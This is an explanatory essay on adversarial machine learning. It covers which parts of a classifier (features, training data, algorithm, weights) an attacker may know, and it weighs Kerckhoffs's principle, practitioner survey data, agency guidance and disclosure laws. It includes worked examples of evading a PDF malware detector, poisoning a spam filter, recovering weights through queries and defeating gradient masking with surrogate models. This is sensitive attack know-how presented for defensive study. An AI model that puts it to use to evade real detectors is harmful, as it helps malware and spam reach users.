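# Public features and secret training data: what secrecy contributes to the security of machine learning

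## What a learned classifier consists of and what an attacker may know

A classifier is a program that sorts objects into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or files into malicious and harmless ones. In machine learning, an algorithm derives the sorting rule from labeled examples, so nobody has to write it by hand. Defenders of computer systems adopted machine learning because attackers kept varying their attacks slightly to evade fixed signatures, and a learned rule can often catch variants that nobody has catalogued yet. But learned rules have their own weaknesses. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies how attackers exploit these weaknesses and what defenders can do about it.

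Every study in the field makes an assumption about how much the attacker knows. In many, the attacker knows which measurements the classifier takes of each object but has not seen the training examples or the numbers that training produced. To judge whether it makes sense to treat the measurements as public and the rest as secret, and how much that secrecy protects anyone, it helps to see what the parts are and how one follows from another.

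### From a file to a label

PDFs make good carriers for malware because they can hold JavaScript, Flash and even whole binary programs. Keywords in the file specify the type of each embedded object. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) attacked a malicious-PDF detector that looks only at how often each keyword occurs. The detector represents a file as a vector x = (x₁, x₂, …) with one count per keyword, about 100 counts in their experiments. The list of things to count is the *feature space*. Two files with the same counts are identical to the detector, whatever the code inside them does.

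The *training data*, D, are vectors of this kind with labels attached, +1 for malicious and −1 for legitimate. Biggio and colleagues took 500 malicious files from a collection called Contagio and 500 harmless ones from the web, and trained on half of the total at a time. A *learning algorithm* then searches a family of functions for the one that fits the labelled examples best by some criterion. In the simplest family, the linear one, the function is a weighted sum:

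g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Training produces the weights w and the offset b, which are called the *parameters*. The support vector machine (SVM), a widely used algorithm, chooses them so that the boundary between the two classes is as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side, with an adjustable penalty for examples that are too close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

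The output g(x) is a score, which a *threshold* turns into a label. With the threshold at zero, a file that scores below zero is labeled legitimate, and any other file is labeled malicious. The defender can lower the threshold to let fewer malicious files through, but this causes more false alarms. Suppose a detector counts three keywords, with invented weights of +1 for each /JavaScript, −1.2 for each /Linearized and −0.1 for each /Comment, and adds an offset of −0.5. A file with three /JavaScript keywords, no /Linearized and two /Comment scores 3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 2.3, so the detector flags it.

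Other detectors have the same structure. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) describes one for Flash files. A parser takes the file apart, a feature extractor turns the pieces into a vector of numbers, and a classifier tuned on a training set classifies the file as malicious or benign.

These parts are less separate than the diagram of such a system suggests, and that matters once someone wants to keep some of them secret. In a linear SVM, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, set out, the weight vector is itself a sum over the training examples:

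w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the i-th training vector, yᵢ is its label, and αᵢ is a number that is zero for every example safely on its own side of the boundary. Anyone who has D and knows the algorithm and its settings can therefore rerun the training and get w, so keeping the parameters secret hides almost nothing when the data are public.

It is less clear how much w reveals about D. The terms of a sum can't be recovered from the sum alone, so a leaked w does not directly reveal D. But non-linear SVMs score a new file by comparing it with stored training examples, so a copy of such a model contains some of the data. The feature list can also reveal a little about the training files if it was drawn from them, as it was when Biggio and colleagues extracted their keywords from the training set.

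### Evasion and poisoning

An attacker can target the classifier at two moments. In *evasion*, the classifier is already in use, and the attacker changes an input so that the classifier misclassifies it. In the invented example above, two extra /Linearized keywords lower the score by 2.4, to −0.1, and the malicious file passes.

An attacker who knows g fully can treat evasion as an optimisation problem. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker looks for the x that minimises g(x) while staying within a set distance of x⁰. Biggio and colleagues let their attacker push the score well below zero, because a file that scores just below zero would be caught if the defender tightened the threshold slightly. The modified file must also still work as malware. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt it, but anyone can append a new version with extra objects, so in their setting the attacker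 could only raise feature counts.

*Poisoning* happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the classifier learns the wrong thing. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives an example for spam. A spammer plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends a harmless-looking message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both contain the same words, so a filter based only on which words occur can't tell them apart. If the filter trains on the harmless one as legitimate mail, it becomes more likely to let the sales pitch through. The trick depends on the filter retraining before the campaign starts, and Barreno and colleagues expect it to work less well for words that strongly indicate spam, such as "Viagra". Poisoning can also aim to make the filter flag legitimate mail as spam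 so often that the user switches it off.

Older papers often use the terms *exploratory* and *causative* attacks, which correspond roughly to evasion and poisoning, although "exploratory" also covers probing a classifier for information.

### Levels of knowledge

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field, write what the attacker knows as a tuple:

θ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data, X the feature set, f the learning algorithm together with the quantity it minimises, and w the learned parameters. A hat over a letter means the attacker lacks that part and has to use a stand-in.

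An attacker with *perfect knowledge*, also called a white-box attacker, knows all four. This setting shows the worst that could happen, whether or not such an attacker exists.

In the typical *limited knowledge*, or grey-box, case, the attacker knows X and f but not D or w. The attacker gathers *surrogate data* from a similar source, ideally one with the same statistical distribution, and trains a *surrogate model* on them. This case is written (D̂, X, f, ŵ). An attacker who also doesn't know the type of algorithm has to guess it, which gives (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). In both cases the attack has to *transfer*, meaning that inputs built to fool the surrogate must also fool the real classifier.

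In the most restricted case, called *zero knowledge* or black-box, the attacker can only send inputs to the classifier and read its answers. Biggio and Roli doubt that the attacker's knowledge is ever really zero. Someone attacking a malware detector has to know whether it inspects code without running it or monitors programs as they run, because inserting code that never executes has no effect on a detector that monitors execution. Someone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and, if it tells animals apart, that its makers trained it on pictures of animals. Biggio and Roli therefore write this case as (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ), with partial knowledge of every component. Their argument is hard to dispute for images but weaker for hand-built features, since an attacker may know that a detector counts PDF keywords without knowing which hundred it counts.

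The term "black-box" has no settled meaning. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) uses it for an attacker who knows the features but not the training data or the type of classifier, and who cannot query the system. Under the survey's definitions, that attacker is grey-box, even though Biggio and Roli co-wrote both papers. To interpret a claim that an attack "works in the black-box setting", a reader needs to know whether the attacker knew the features and whether queries were allowed.

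| Setting | Training data D | Features X | Algorithm f | Parameters w | Queries to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box (Biggio and Roli) | known | known | known | known | unnecessary |
| Grey-box, surrogate data (Biggio and Roli) | stand-in | known | known | estimated | possible |
| Grey-box, surrogate learner (Biggio and Roli) | stand-in | known | stand-in | estimated | possible |
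| Black-box (Biggio and Roli) | stand-in | partly known | stand-in | estimated | yes |
| Black-box (Demontis and colleagues) | stand-in | known | stand-in | estimated | no |

The meaning of "perfect knowledge" also varies a little. In the 2014 chapter on support vector machines, Biggio and colleagues give their perfectly informed evader the features and the scoring function g(x), but not the training data D. This makes no difference to evasion, since an attacker who can compute g(x) doesn't need D. It would matter for poisoning, because the effect of a new training example depends on the examples already there. Keeping the training data secret could therefore give different amounts of protection against the two attacks.

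### Kerckhoffs's principle

The practice of assuming that the attacker knows part of the system comes from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire* in 1883. The second, which *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes in French and English, is that the method must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put it more bluntly as "The enemy knows the system." All the security has to rest on the *key*, a small secret that the users can replace easily if it gets out. The designer may still keep the design secret, but should judge the cipher as if the enemy already had it.

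*Security through obscurity* means relying on the secrecy of the design as the main protection. In the 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues apply the term to machine learning. A classifier might well look safer if a researcher assumes that the attacker knows only some of the features, or nothing about the algorithm. But that extra safety would last only as long as the secrets did, and such secrets may be impractical to keep. Biggio and colleagues allow secrets but want each one to have a good justification. They write that researchers therefore often assume the attacker knows at least the learning algorithm and the features.

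The analogy with ciphers is limited. A cipher's designer deliberately separates the method from the key, but nobody has made such a separation in a classifier. The algorithm corresponds fairly closely to the method. The parameters are somewhat like a key, since they are a string of numbers needed to compute the output, but the defender has to retrain the classifier to change them, and every answer it gives depends on them. The training data are large and often come from sources that other people can access. The features could be counted as part of either the method or the key.

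### How the assumption took shape

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The spammer in this game knows everything, including the probability that the filter's model assigns to each feature in spam and in legitimate mail. The spammer needs this knowledge to compute the easiest set of changes that gets a message through, which depends on exactly how much each change moves the score. Dalvi and colleagues noted that complete information is a standard assumption in game theory and unlikely in practice, though they thought each side could usually make a rough guess at the other's parameters.

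A year later, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this assumption unrealistic, because real adversaries have to learn about a classifier from prior knowledge, observation and experiment. Their attacker doesn't know the model, but has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit others and see the verdict. The attacker also knows the features. Lowd and Meek admitted that this was an idealisation, and that in some domains an attacker would struggle to work out how the system represents an object. They studied how to reverse-engineer a classifier once the representation is known, and set aside the problem of discovering the representation. At this stage, then, the features were assumed to be public largely for convenience, so that researchers could study one unknown at a time.

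Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley approached the question from computer security. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) proposed the taxonomy of causative and exploratory attacks and followed standard practice in treating the learning algorithm as common knowledge. They thought hiding the features might be realistic for a system with few deployments, but found it "unclear how much is gained" by hiding the training set, since an attacker who knows anything about the problem already knows part of what the set contains. They listed as an open problem how crucial it is to keep information from the adversary. Barreno and colleagues (2010) assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm and, in many cases, some or all of the information about the training set, reasoning that it is better to overestimate an attacker than to underestimate one.

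*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) refers to Kerckhoffs by name and considers each part of the system in turn. It says designers should assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. The features could in principle stay secret, but many tasks use the same standard ones, and an attacker may be able to approximate unusual features with simpler ones. The paper considers secrecy a more reasonable assumption for the training data, because in many settings a separate part of the system already protects users' data. It also warns that a defender may be too pessimistic in planning only for an attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and the data, and can therefore reconstruct the classifier exactly.

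Earlier work had described the asymmetry in prose before Biggio's group turned it into a standard experimental set-up. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) still gave their attacker the training data, but they called this generally unrealistic and noted that a surrogate set from the same distribution could replace it. The 2013 evasion paper introduced the version that later work kept using, in which a limited-knowledge attacker knows the feature representation and the type of classifier but not the training data or the learned model, and can collect surrogate data. In their 2017 survey, Biggio and Roli described this as the typical case.

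Researchers treated the features as public because standard features are easy to guess and a sound design should not depend on hiding them. They treated the data and the model as secret mostly because they judged that attackers usually lack them. But lacking them may not hinder an attacker much. In the 2013 experiments, an attacker with a surrogate set of only 100 files evaded the detectors almost as often as one who knew the model. Barreno and colleagues left open in 2006 how much security is gained by hiding the training data and model from an attacker who has the features, and that question still needs an answer.

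## The case for public features with secret data and models

A defender who takes this position assumes that the attacker has the feature list and knows the learning algorithm, and keeps only the training examples and the learned parameters private. Features are hard to keep secret because they tend to leak whatever the defender does. Protecting the data and parameters takes little extra effort, since they tend to stay inside the organisation anyway, often for reasons unrelated to attacks.

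### Why features become public

A detector can only measure what is in the object it examines, and that object usually follows a published standard. Someone who writes a malicious PDF must already know the PDF format, because the file has to open in an ordinary reader, and the format's keywords are an obvious thing to count. The same holds for email headers and network traffic. The standard narrows down what a detector might measure, though it doesn't reveal which measurements a particular detector takes.

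With text, the attacker may not need the exact list of features. Barreno and colleagues give three ways to represent an email: whether each word occurs, how often it occurs compared with ordinary language, and how often each run of n characters occurs. A spammer who pads a message with words from business correspondence changes all three at once. This is a simple example of Huang and colleagues' point about approximating special features with simpler ones.

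Many detectors also began as research. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Machine learning principles*, last revised in May 2024, points out that much of the industry has roots in academia, where people share their work, and that details of many models in operation may already be public. A paper about a detector usually has to describe the features, since nobody could reproduce the result without them. Researchers can still withhold the data if it consists of other people's mail.

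Products can also expose their features. Antivirus software that checks files on a customer's computer has to carry the code that turns a file into numbers, and a patient attacker can reverse-engineer that code. For this reason, MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and countermeasures run by the US non-profit MITRE, suggests that defenders consider computing features in the cloud. However, a product exposes its features while hiding its parameters only if the customer's machine extracts the features and a server scores them. A detector that runs entirely on the customer's machine also exposes its parameters, so only the training data stay secret. A detector that runs on the vendor's server can keep both the feature extractor and the model there.

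The law requires lenders to disclose some of the features they use. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific reasons, either immediately or on request. Each letter names a few features, such as income or length of credit history, so a collection of letters would reveal many of the features the lender uses. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, in a case about a credit score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain intelligibly how it used the person's data to reach the score. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, and a court or regulator can decide how far trade secrets limit the disclosure. A lender may therefore have to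 disclose which facts counted while keeping its weights secret, which is roughly the asymmetry that the security literature assumes. Spam and malware filters face much weaker disclosure requirements.

In its taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists knowledge of the feature representation among the common assumptions about grey-box attackers. It calls this assumption important in fields such as cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, where systems extract features before training.

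### Why data and models stay private

Training data often contain private information. Spam filters are trained on real mail, fraud detectors on real payments, and diagnostic models on real patients' records. Privacy law and contracts restrict what an organisation may share, whether or not anyone tries to fool the classifier.

Secrecy also has financial value because collecting, cleaning and labelling data is expensive, as the NCSC notes, and a competitor who obtained the labelled set would avoid that expense. The agency describes a developer's digital assets as a large investment of resources and intellectual property, which makes them an attractive target for thieves. The data may also contain business secrets unrelated to the classifier. In *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025) consider a company that wants to train a model on its own data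 without the model leaking the contents. The standard remedy, differential privacy, limits how much any one record can influence the trained model. They argue that this may be too demanding for a company that owns all the data itself, since it reduces accuracy or requires a very large dataset. They propose limiting the probability that someone could reconstruct each particular secret.

Their problem also shows why an organisation that wants to keep its data private often has to keep the model private too. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points to a large literature on extracting training examples from finished models and on testing whether a given record was in the training set. It also cites theoretical results suggesting that the examples closest to the decision boundary leave the clearest traces in the parameters. This is consistent with the linear support vector machine,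 whose weights do not depend on the examples safely on their own side of the boundary.

These reasons are all legal or commercial. Barreno and colleagues briefly add a security reason, which is that an attacker who lacks the training data has more trouble reconstructing the classifier's internal state. They note that secrecy conflicts with the defender's need for data that fairly represent the real world, because the more representative the data are, the more they resemble what anyone can observe. They conclude that completely secret training data are difficult to use in most situations.

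Privacy and security require secrecy about different things. A company has to hide a customer's messages to protect that customer's privacy, but to stop an attacker from assembling a good surrogate set, it would have to hide what messages of that kind look like in general, which no privacy law requires. A mail provider could meet all its legal duties, never leak an email, and still face spammers who know quite well what its users' mail is like, because the spammers receive mail themselves.

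### Huang and colleagues on what an attacker can realistically know

Huang and colleagues give the fullest argument for treating the parts differently. They read Kerckhoffs's principle more mildly than usual, as saying that security should not rely on "unrealistic expectations of secrecy". On this reading, a system can still rely on secrets, but its designers have to judge how likely each one is to stay secret, and the answer can differ from part to part.

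They see a secret random component, such as a random starting state for training, as one possible exception to the rule that the attacker knows the algorithm. This would help only if the random choice changed the outcome, but many starting states may lead to the same decision function. They knew of no strong guarantees from this sort of randomisation in security applications.

They doubt that features can be kept secret, but don't rule it out. An attacker may be unable to know or infer features that someone designed for one specialised problem, or that a selection procedure chose as the most informative. The designer has to check this in each case. An attacker would easily guess that a spam filter uses word counts, but might not be able to guess a set of unusual measurements that a company developed privately and never shipped.

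The argument rests mostly on their point that other parts of the system often protect the data already, which is a good point, though a limited one. The mail provider already has access controls, legal duties and a reputation to lose, so the classifier's designer doesn't have to create new secrecy rules and hope that staff follow them. The assumption that data will stay secret is more believable when an organisation has several independent motives to protect it than when secrecy serves only to protect the classifier.

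Huang and colleagues then list ways around the protection. An attacker can learn part of the data by acting outside the system. For example, a spammer who sends messages to the filter knows some of what it has received. The attacker may also be an insider. General facts, such as common words in email or typical message lengths, are available to anyone, although they are less specific than the data themselves. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker has partial knowledge of the data, and they want analysts to measure how much each additional piece of knowledge helps the attacker.

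Assuming the worst, the excess pessimism that Huang and colleagues warn against, could lead a company to choose the worse of two spam filters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that filter A misses 1 percent of ordinary spam but every message from an attacker who knows everything, while filter B misses 5 percent of ordinary spam and half of that attacker's messages. A company that considered only this attacker would choose B. But if such attackers send one spam message in a thousand, A lets through about 11 of every thousand spam messages and B about 50. B becomes the better choice only if such attackers send more than about 7 percent of the spam.

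The share of well-informed attackers in this kind of calculation isn't fixed. If a single attacker obtains the model and sells a tool that exploits it, the share can jump from almost nothing to a large part of the traffic, and the company that chose A will find out late. The calculation also depends on how many attackers know the secret, which is hard to estimate because an attacker who has stolen a model has every reason to keep quiet about it. According to NIST, researchers analyse the worst case, an attacker with full knowledge, mainly to test how vulnerable a system could be and to evaluate defences. A defender can run that test and still plan day-to-day operation around attackers who know less.

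### What practitioners report

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked people who build machine learning systems whether outsiders do in fact lack access to their data and models. They ran the survey between April and July 2023, recruiting through Twitter and LinkedIn, personal contacts, and Slack communities for people who work with machine learning. They paid nobody and did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT. 271 practitioners took part, of whom 201 answered every question. About half had models in production, and 13.7 percent came from cybersecurity companies.

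The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions about the respondents, their AI projects and their views on AI security. Respondents with several projects chose one to answer about. The relevant questions were about who could access the training data, the model, the inputs it receives in use and its outputs. The answers distinguished access within the company, including its clients, from access by third parties.

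| Part of the system | No access | Open to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| The model itself | 75.5% | 7.7% |
| Submitting inputs (queries) | 48.1% | 39.5% |
| Seeing outputs | 37% | 49.1% |

The remaining respondents in each row gave another answer or none. The most common arrangement, at 32.8 percent of the sample, let third parties submit inputs and see outputs but gave them neither the data nor the model. Another 25.1 percent gave no access, and 7.4 percent accepted inputs without showing the results. Among the 203 people who answered all four questions, about 87 percent kept both the training data and the model closed to outsiders, so "secret data and models" describes ordinary practice well.

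Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with what published attacks require and concluded that research often assumes attackers have more access than they do in practice. Only 4.1 percent of respondents gave third parties both the model and the ability to submit inputs, which white-box evasion requires. 34.6 percent let third parties submit inputs, with or without access to the model. Most of the poisoning papers they considered assumed the attacker could alter 10 to 30 percent of the training data, whereas respondents tended to take either none of their data or a large part of it from public sources.

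Grosse and colleagues also found a mismatch in the number of queries. Of eleven papers on black-box evasion, eight described attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8 percent of respondents allowed a number in that range. Most systems that accepted queries allowed either fewer than 100 or an unlimited number. The mismatch is smaller than these figures suggest, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit. When they account for this in attacks that copy a model, about 29 percent of the systems in their sample allow at least 100 queries.

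The survey supports the claim that outsiders usually don't have the training data, but it measured what companies permit, not what attackers manage to find out. Among respondents whose training data were closed, at least 42 percent took some of it from public sources, which attackers can also visit, and about 17 percent took more than half from them. Grosse and colleagues warn that respondents could report only the channels they knew of, and that the real exposure may be larger. The sample also leans towards Europe and North America.

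The survey provides no usable data on the other half of the position, that features are public. The questionnaire asked how secret the encoding of the inputs was, on a scale from 1 to 100, but Grosse and colleagues dropped the question because the answers clustered around the middle, which suggested that it was not informative enough to be useful. In their discussion, they write that feature encodings in tasks such as malware detection are secret and that this limits the attacker. That contradicts the usual assumption in the field where researchers rely on it most. So the belief that attackers know the features rests on the arguments about formats, publications and shipped code.

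Grosse and colleagues also used their survey to test whether access to the data, the model or the outputs varied with respondents' knowledge of security, or of AI security in particular, and found no significant relationship. They infer that security is not a primary influence on decisions about access, and suggest that business model, application and industry may explain them better. The evidence is thin, because they tested 56 combinations and therefore set a strict threshold for significance, so they could easily have missed a weak relationship. But it is consistent with the other evidence. Companies seem to keep data and models secret mostly because they are valuable and confidential, and any protection this gives the classifier is a by-product.

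### Official advice to publish less

Security agencies do give a security reason for secrecy. One of the NCSC's principles is to "minimise an adversary's knowledge". It explains that attacks often begin with reconnaissance, and that publishing too much about a model's performance, architecture and training data can help an adversary prepare one. In its example, a company announces that it has adapted an openly available model. An attacker can then download the original model, develop an attack on it at leisure and try that attack on the company's version. The NCSC recommends that organisations review what they release, including marketing material, privacy policies and academic papers, and brief non-technical staff on the risk.

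The agency says that sharing information about designs and attacks benefits everyone who uses machine learning, and asks organisations to weigh that benefit against the risk. For systems in operation, it proposes giving different users different amounts of detail. An engineer may need exact scores, while an ordinary user may need only the verdict, or a graph instead of the raw numbers.

The July 2026 revision of MITRE ATLAS goes further, advising organisations to limit public release of the data, algorithms, model architectures and saved models they use in production, and of anything representative of them. Restricting representative data matters because an attacker can use it as surrogate data, which provides much of what the real training set would. ATLAS also suggests limiting the release of researchers' names and department structures from which outsiders could infer technical details.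 Within the organisation, it advises giving only approved users access to training data.

NCSC New Zealand's *Joint Guidance* (2025), written with the US National Security Agency and other partners, sets out general practices for securing the data that organisations use to train, test and operate AI, with particular attention to sensitive and proprietary material. The guidance combines commercial and security motives for protecting data, as most organisations probably do.

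None of this guidance officially supports leaving features public. ATLAS recommends moving feature extraction to the cloud where possible, and the NCSC warns that even learning how a system prepares its inputs, such as their shape, brings an attacker closer to full knowledge. The agencies believe every detail helps the attacker somewhat, so a defender should reveal as few as the purpose allows. They differ from the defender described at the start of this section only in that they would still try to protect the features, which that defender does not try to keep secret.

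The agencies give no measurements of how much protection their advice provides, but one experiment lends some support to their intuition that an attacker can use information that looks harmless. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) studied attackers who build misleading images on a model of their own and hope that the images also fool the target. In tests on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, these attackers could do better if their own model matched the target in whether it had been defended against such attacks. A company that announces "our model is defended" may therefore help attackers, even if it doesn't explain how the defence works. The experiment covered only image classifiers and attacks transferred from one model to another, so it is not direct evidence about hiding training data.

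### Laws that require disclosure of training data

Some legislators have begun to require companies to disclose information about their training data, although security agencies advise them to limit such disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content used for training. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025, and the requirement began to apply to new models that August. The summary must describe the main sources of data, including the web domains that supplied the most material. It does not have to reproduce the data, and the Act requires the Commission's office to take trade secrets into account. The summary's main purpose is to let copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest find out whether their material was used.

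California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their training datasets since January 2026. The description includes the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, raising the commercial objection, among other things, that it forces the company to give up trade secrets. The legislature had already addressed one security objection by exempting systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity.

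Large AI developers have been voluntarily disclosing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores these developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, though the criteria had also changed. Training data was among the subjects companies revealed least about.

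Neither law applies to a company's spam filter or malware detector unless the system falls within these categories, so the data for most classifiers in the security literature can legally stay as private as before. Where the laws do apply, they make the sources of the data public but leave the individual records hidden. That is a reasonable compromise between the interests of copyright holders and the protection of trade secrets. However, an attacker who wants surrogate data from a similar distribution may find a list of sources more useful than the records themselves.

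## The case for assuming the attacker knows everything but a key

On the strict view, the only good measure of a classifier's security is how well it would hold up if its training data and weights got out, even if its owner keeps them private. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state this view most carefully in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The paper is a guide for researchers who test defences against *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered, usually slightly, to make a model misjudge them. They wrote it because other researchers had quickly shown that most published defences were ineffective.

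They follow Kerckhoffs's principle and think it unreasonable to expect a defence algorithm to stay secret, even when the attacker has no access to the model. In the white-box tests they recommend, the attacker also has the model's parameters.

### Two conditions on a secret

Carlini and colleagues don't ask defenders to publish everything. Cryptographers keep keys secret, and the defender of a classifier may also keep a small amount of information secret, but has to justify doing so. A legitimate secret, they write, generally meets at least two conditions:

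1. The defender can replace it easily. If the old secret leaks, there is an efficient way to generate a new one.
2. An attacker cannot extract it. Someone who queries the system learns nothing about the secret from the answers.

The first condition matters because nobody can take back a leak. Someone whose password leaks can choose another in a minute, but if replacing a secret takes six months, the attacker can use it for six months. The replacement must also make the old secret useless, which Carlini and colleagues don't spell out. If the new secret closely resembles the old one, an attacker who stole the old one still has most of what they need.

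The second condition matters because a classifier has to give answers to be useful. A spammer can open an account with a mail provider, send messages to it and see which ones arrive. If each verdict reveals a little of the secret, ordinary operation gradually exposes it, and any replacement is exposed in the same way.

Their example of an acceptable secret is randomness that the defender draws afresh for each input. The attacker may know the distribution, but not the next numbers drawn from it. Their counterexample is a random vector that the defender chooses once and adds to every output. Suppose the vector adds 0.2 to a score. An attacker who expects 0.5 and sees 0.7 can find the hidden number by subtraction.

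### Which parts of a classifier could serve as a key

Carlini and colleagues don't go through the parts of a classifier one by one, but their conditions are easy to apply to each.

| Part | Can the defender replace it easily? | Does it stay hidden from someone who queries? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature list | No. New features need new extraction code and a retrained model. | Partly. An attacker can change one property at a time and see whether the answer moves. |
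| Learning algorithm | No. A switch means retraining, and there are few common alternatives. | Partly. An attacker can often guess it. |
| Training data | No. The defender has to collect and label new examples. | Partly. Answers reveal little about most single records, but more about the general pattern. |
| Weights | Partly. Retraining may be quick, but the new model resembles the old one. | No. Every answer depends on them. |
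| Decision threshold | Yes, within the range of false alarms that users tolerate. | No. An attacker can edit a file step by step until the verdict flips. |
| Random seed, used once in training | Only by retraining. | The seed does, but the answers reveal the model it helped to produce. |
| Random numbers, fresh for each input | Yes, automatically. | Yes, if past draws don't help to predict the next one. |

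Only the last row clearly meets both conditions. Of the others, the threshold comes closest because a defender can change it in seconds. However, an attacker can find the new value almost as fast.

Training data make a poor key because any replacement has to resemble the original. A vendor whose collection of malicious PDFs leaked could gather a completely new one, at some expense. But the new files would follow the same format and use many of the same tricks, and if they didn't, a detector trained on them would miss the malware that people send. A new cipher key, by contrast, can be entirely unlike the old one without weakening the cipher.

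Weights have the same problem. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) tested altered images on several classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Images built against the Inception v3 model made it err 69.6 percent of the time, and images built against a different network, Inception v4, made v3 err 43.8 percent of the time. Some of those errors would have happened without any attack, but the figures suggest that a thief who has last year's model could use it to build attacks that often work on this year's.

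An attacker can also work out the weights from the detector's answers. Suppose the invented detector that counts three PDF keywords reports its score. A file with none of the keywords scores −0.5, which is the offset. A file with one /JavaScript and neither of the others scores 0.5, so that weight must be 1. Two more queries give the other weights. Real detectors have more features and often return only a verdict, which slows the attacker, but each verdict still shows which side of the boundary a file is on.

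### How much fresh randomness protects

A secret can meet both conditions and still protect very little. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied three image defences that add random noise to the input before classifying it. They first considered an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly. If the defence classifies the image correctly with probability p on each independent try, it gets all N tries right with probability p^N. At p = 0.9, it has about a 35 percent chance of making no mistake in ten tries. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so repeating the image doesn't help the attacker.

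Lucas and colleagues then made each defence use the same noise pattern for every input, and attacked both the fixed and random versions with full knowledge of the model. Two of the defences were about as robust as before. The third, DiffPure, which uses an image-generating model to clean up the noisy input, classified 67 percent of the attacked images correctly with one fixed pattern, 83 percent with two alternating patterns, and 88 percent with fresh noise. So most of DiffPure's protection came from the cleaning step, and little of the rest depended on the noise being unpredictable.

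The reason is probably that a classifier has to give the right answer whatever noise it draws. If the noise changed the output as thoroughly as a new key changes an encrypted message, the classifier would be useless. So the noise can only vary the details, and an attacker who knows its distribution can attack the classifier's average behaviour. To do more than this, a key has to change what the classifier measures or computes, as defences built on keyed features try to do.

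### Gradient masking

The *gradient* of a classifier's score shows how fast the score changes when each feature changes slightly. In a linear classifier, it is the weight vector. A white-box attacker computes the gradient, moves the input a little in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats. Keeping the weights secret hides the gradient. A defender can also build a model whose gradient is useless even to someone who has the weights. Researchers call this *gradient masking*.

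Suppose the defender changes the invented PDF detector so that it outputs only 1 for malicious and 0 for legitimate. A small change in a keyword count now almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow. A researcher who tried only this attack would report that the detector had become robust.

But the boundary between the two classes hasn't moved, and adding two more /Linearized keywords still moves the malicious file across it. The attacker discovers this by training a surrogate model, either on similar files or on labels from the detector. The surrogate has an ordinary gradient, which points towards adding /Linearized. If the surrogate has learned roughly the same boundary as the detector, a file that fools it will usually fool the detector too.

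This happened with defensive distillation, which trains a neural network so that its gradients become very small near the training examples. Brendel and colleagues recount in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that the defence cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100 percent to 0.5 percent. Carlini and Wagner then aimed the same attacks at the network's raw scores, before the last step turns them into probabilities, and success returned to almost 100 percent. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel, two of the defence's inventors, accepted that distillation had destroyed the gradients that some attacks need instead of reducing the model's error.

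An attacker can also use a surrogate to get around the defence without access to the inside of the network. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues showed this for distillation and for *adversarial training*, in which the defender adds altered examples with correct labels to the training data. They trained a recogniser of handwritten digits on images with pixels shifted by 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then attacked it with shifts of 0.4. Images built using the recogniser itself succeeded 43 percent of the time, while those built using a surrogate succeeded 71 percent of the time. When they trained on shifts of 0.3 instead, the direct attack succeeded 30 percent of the time and the surrogate attack only 10 percent. The stronger training had apparently removed much of the weakness, leaving less for the surrogate to expose.

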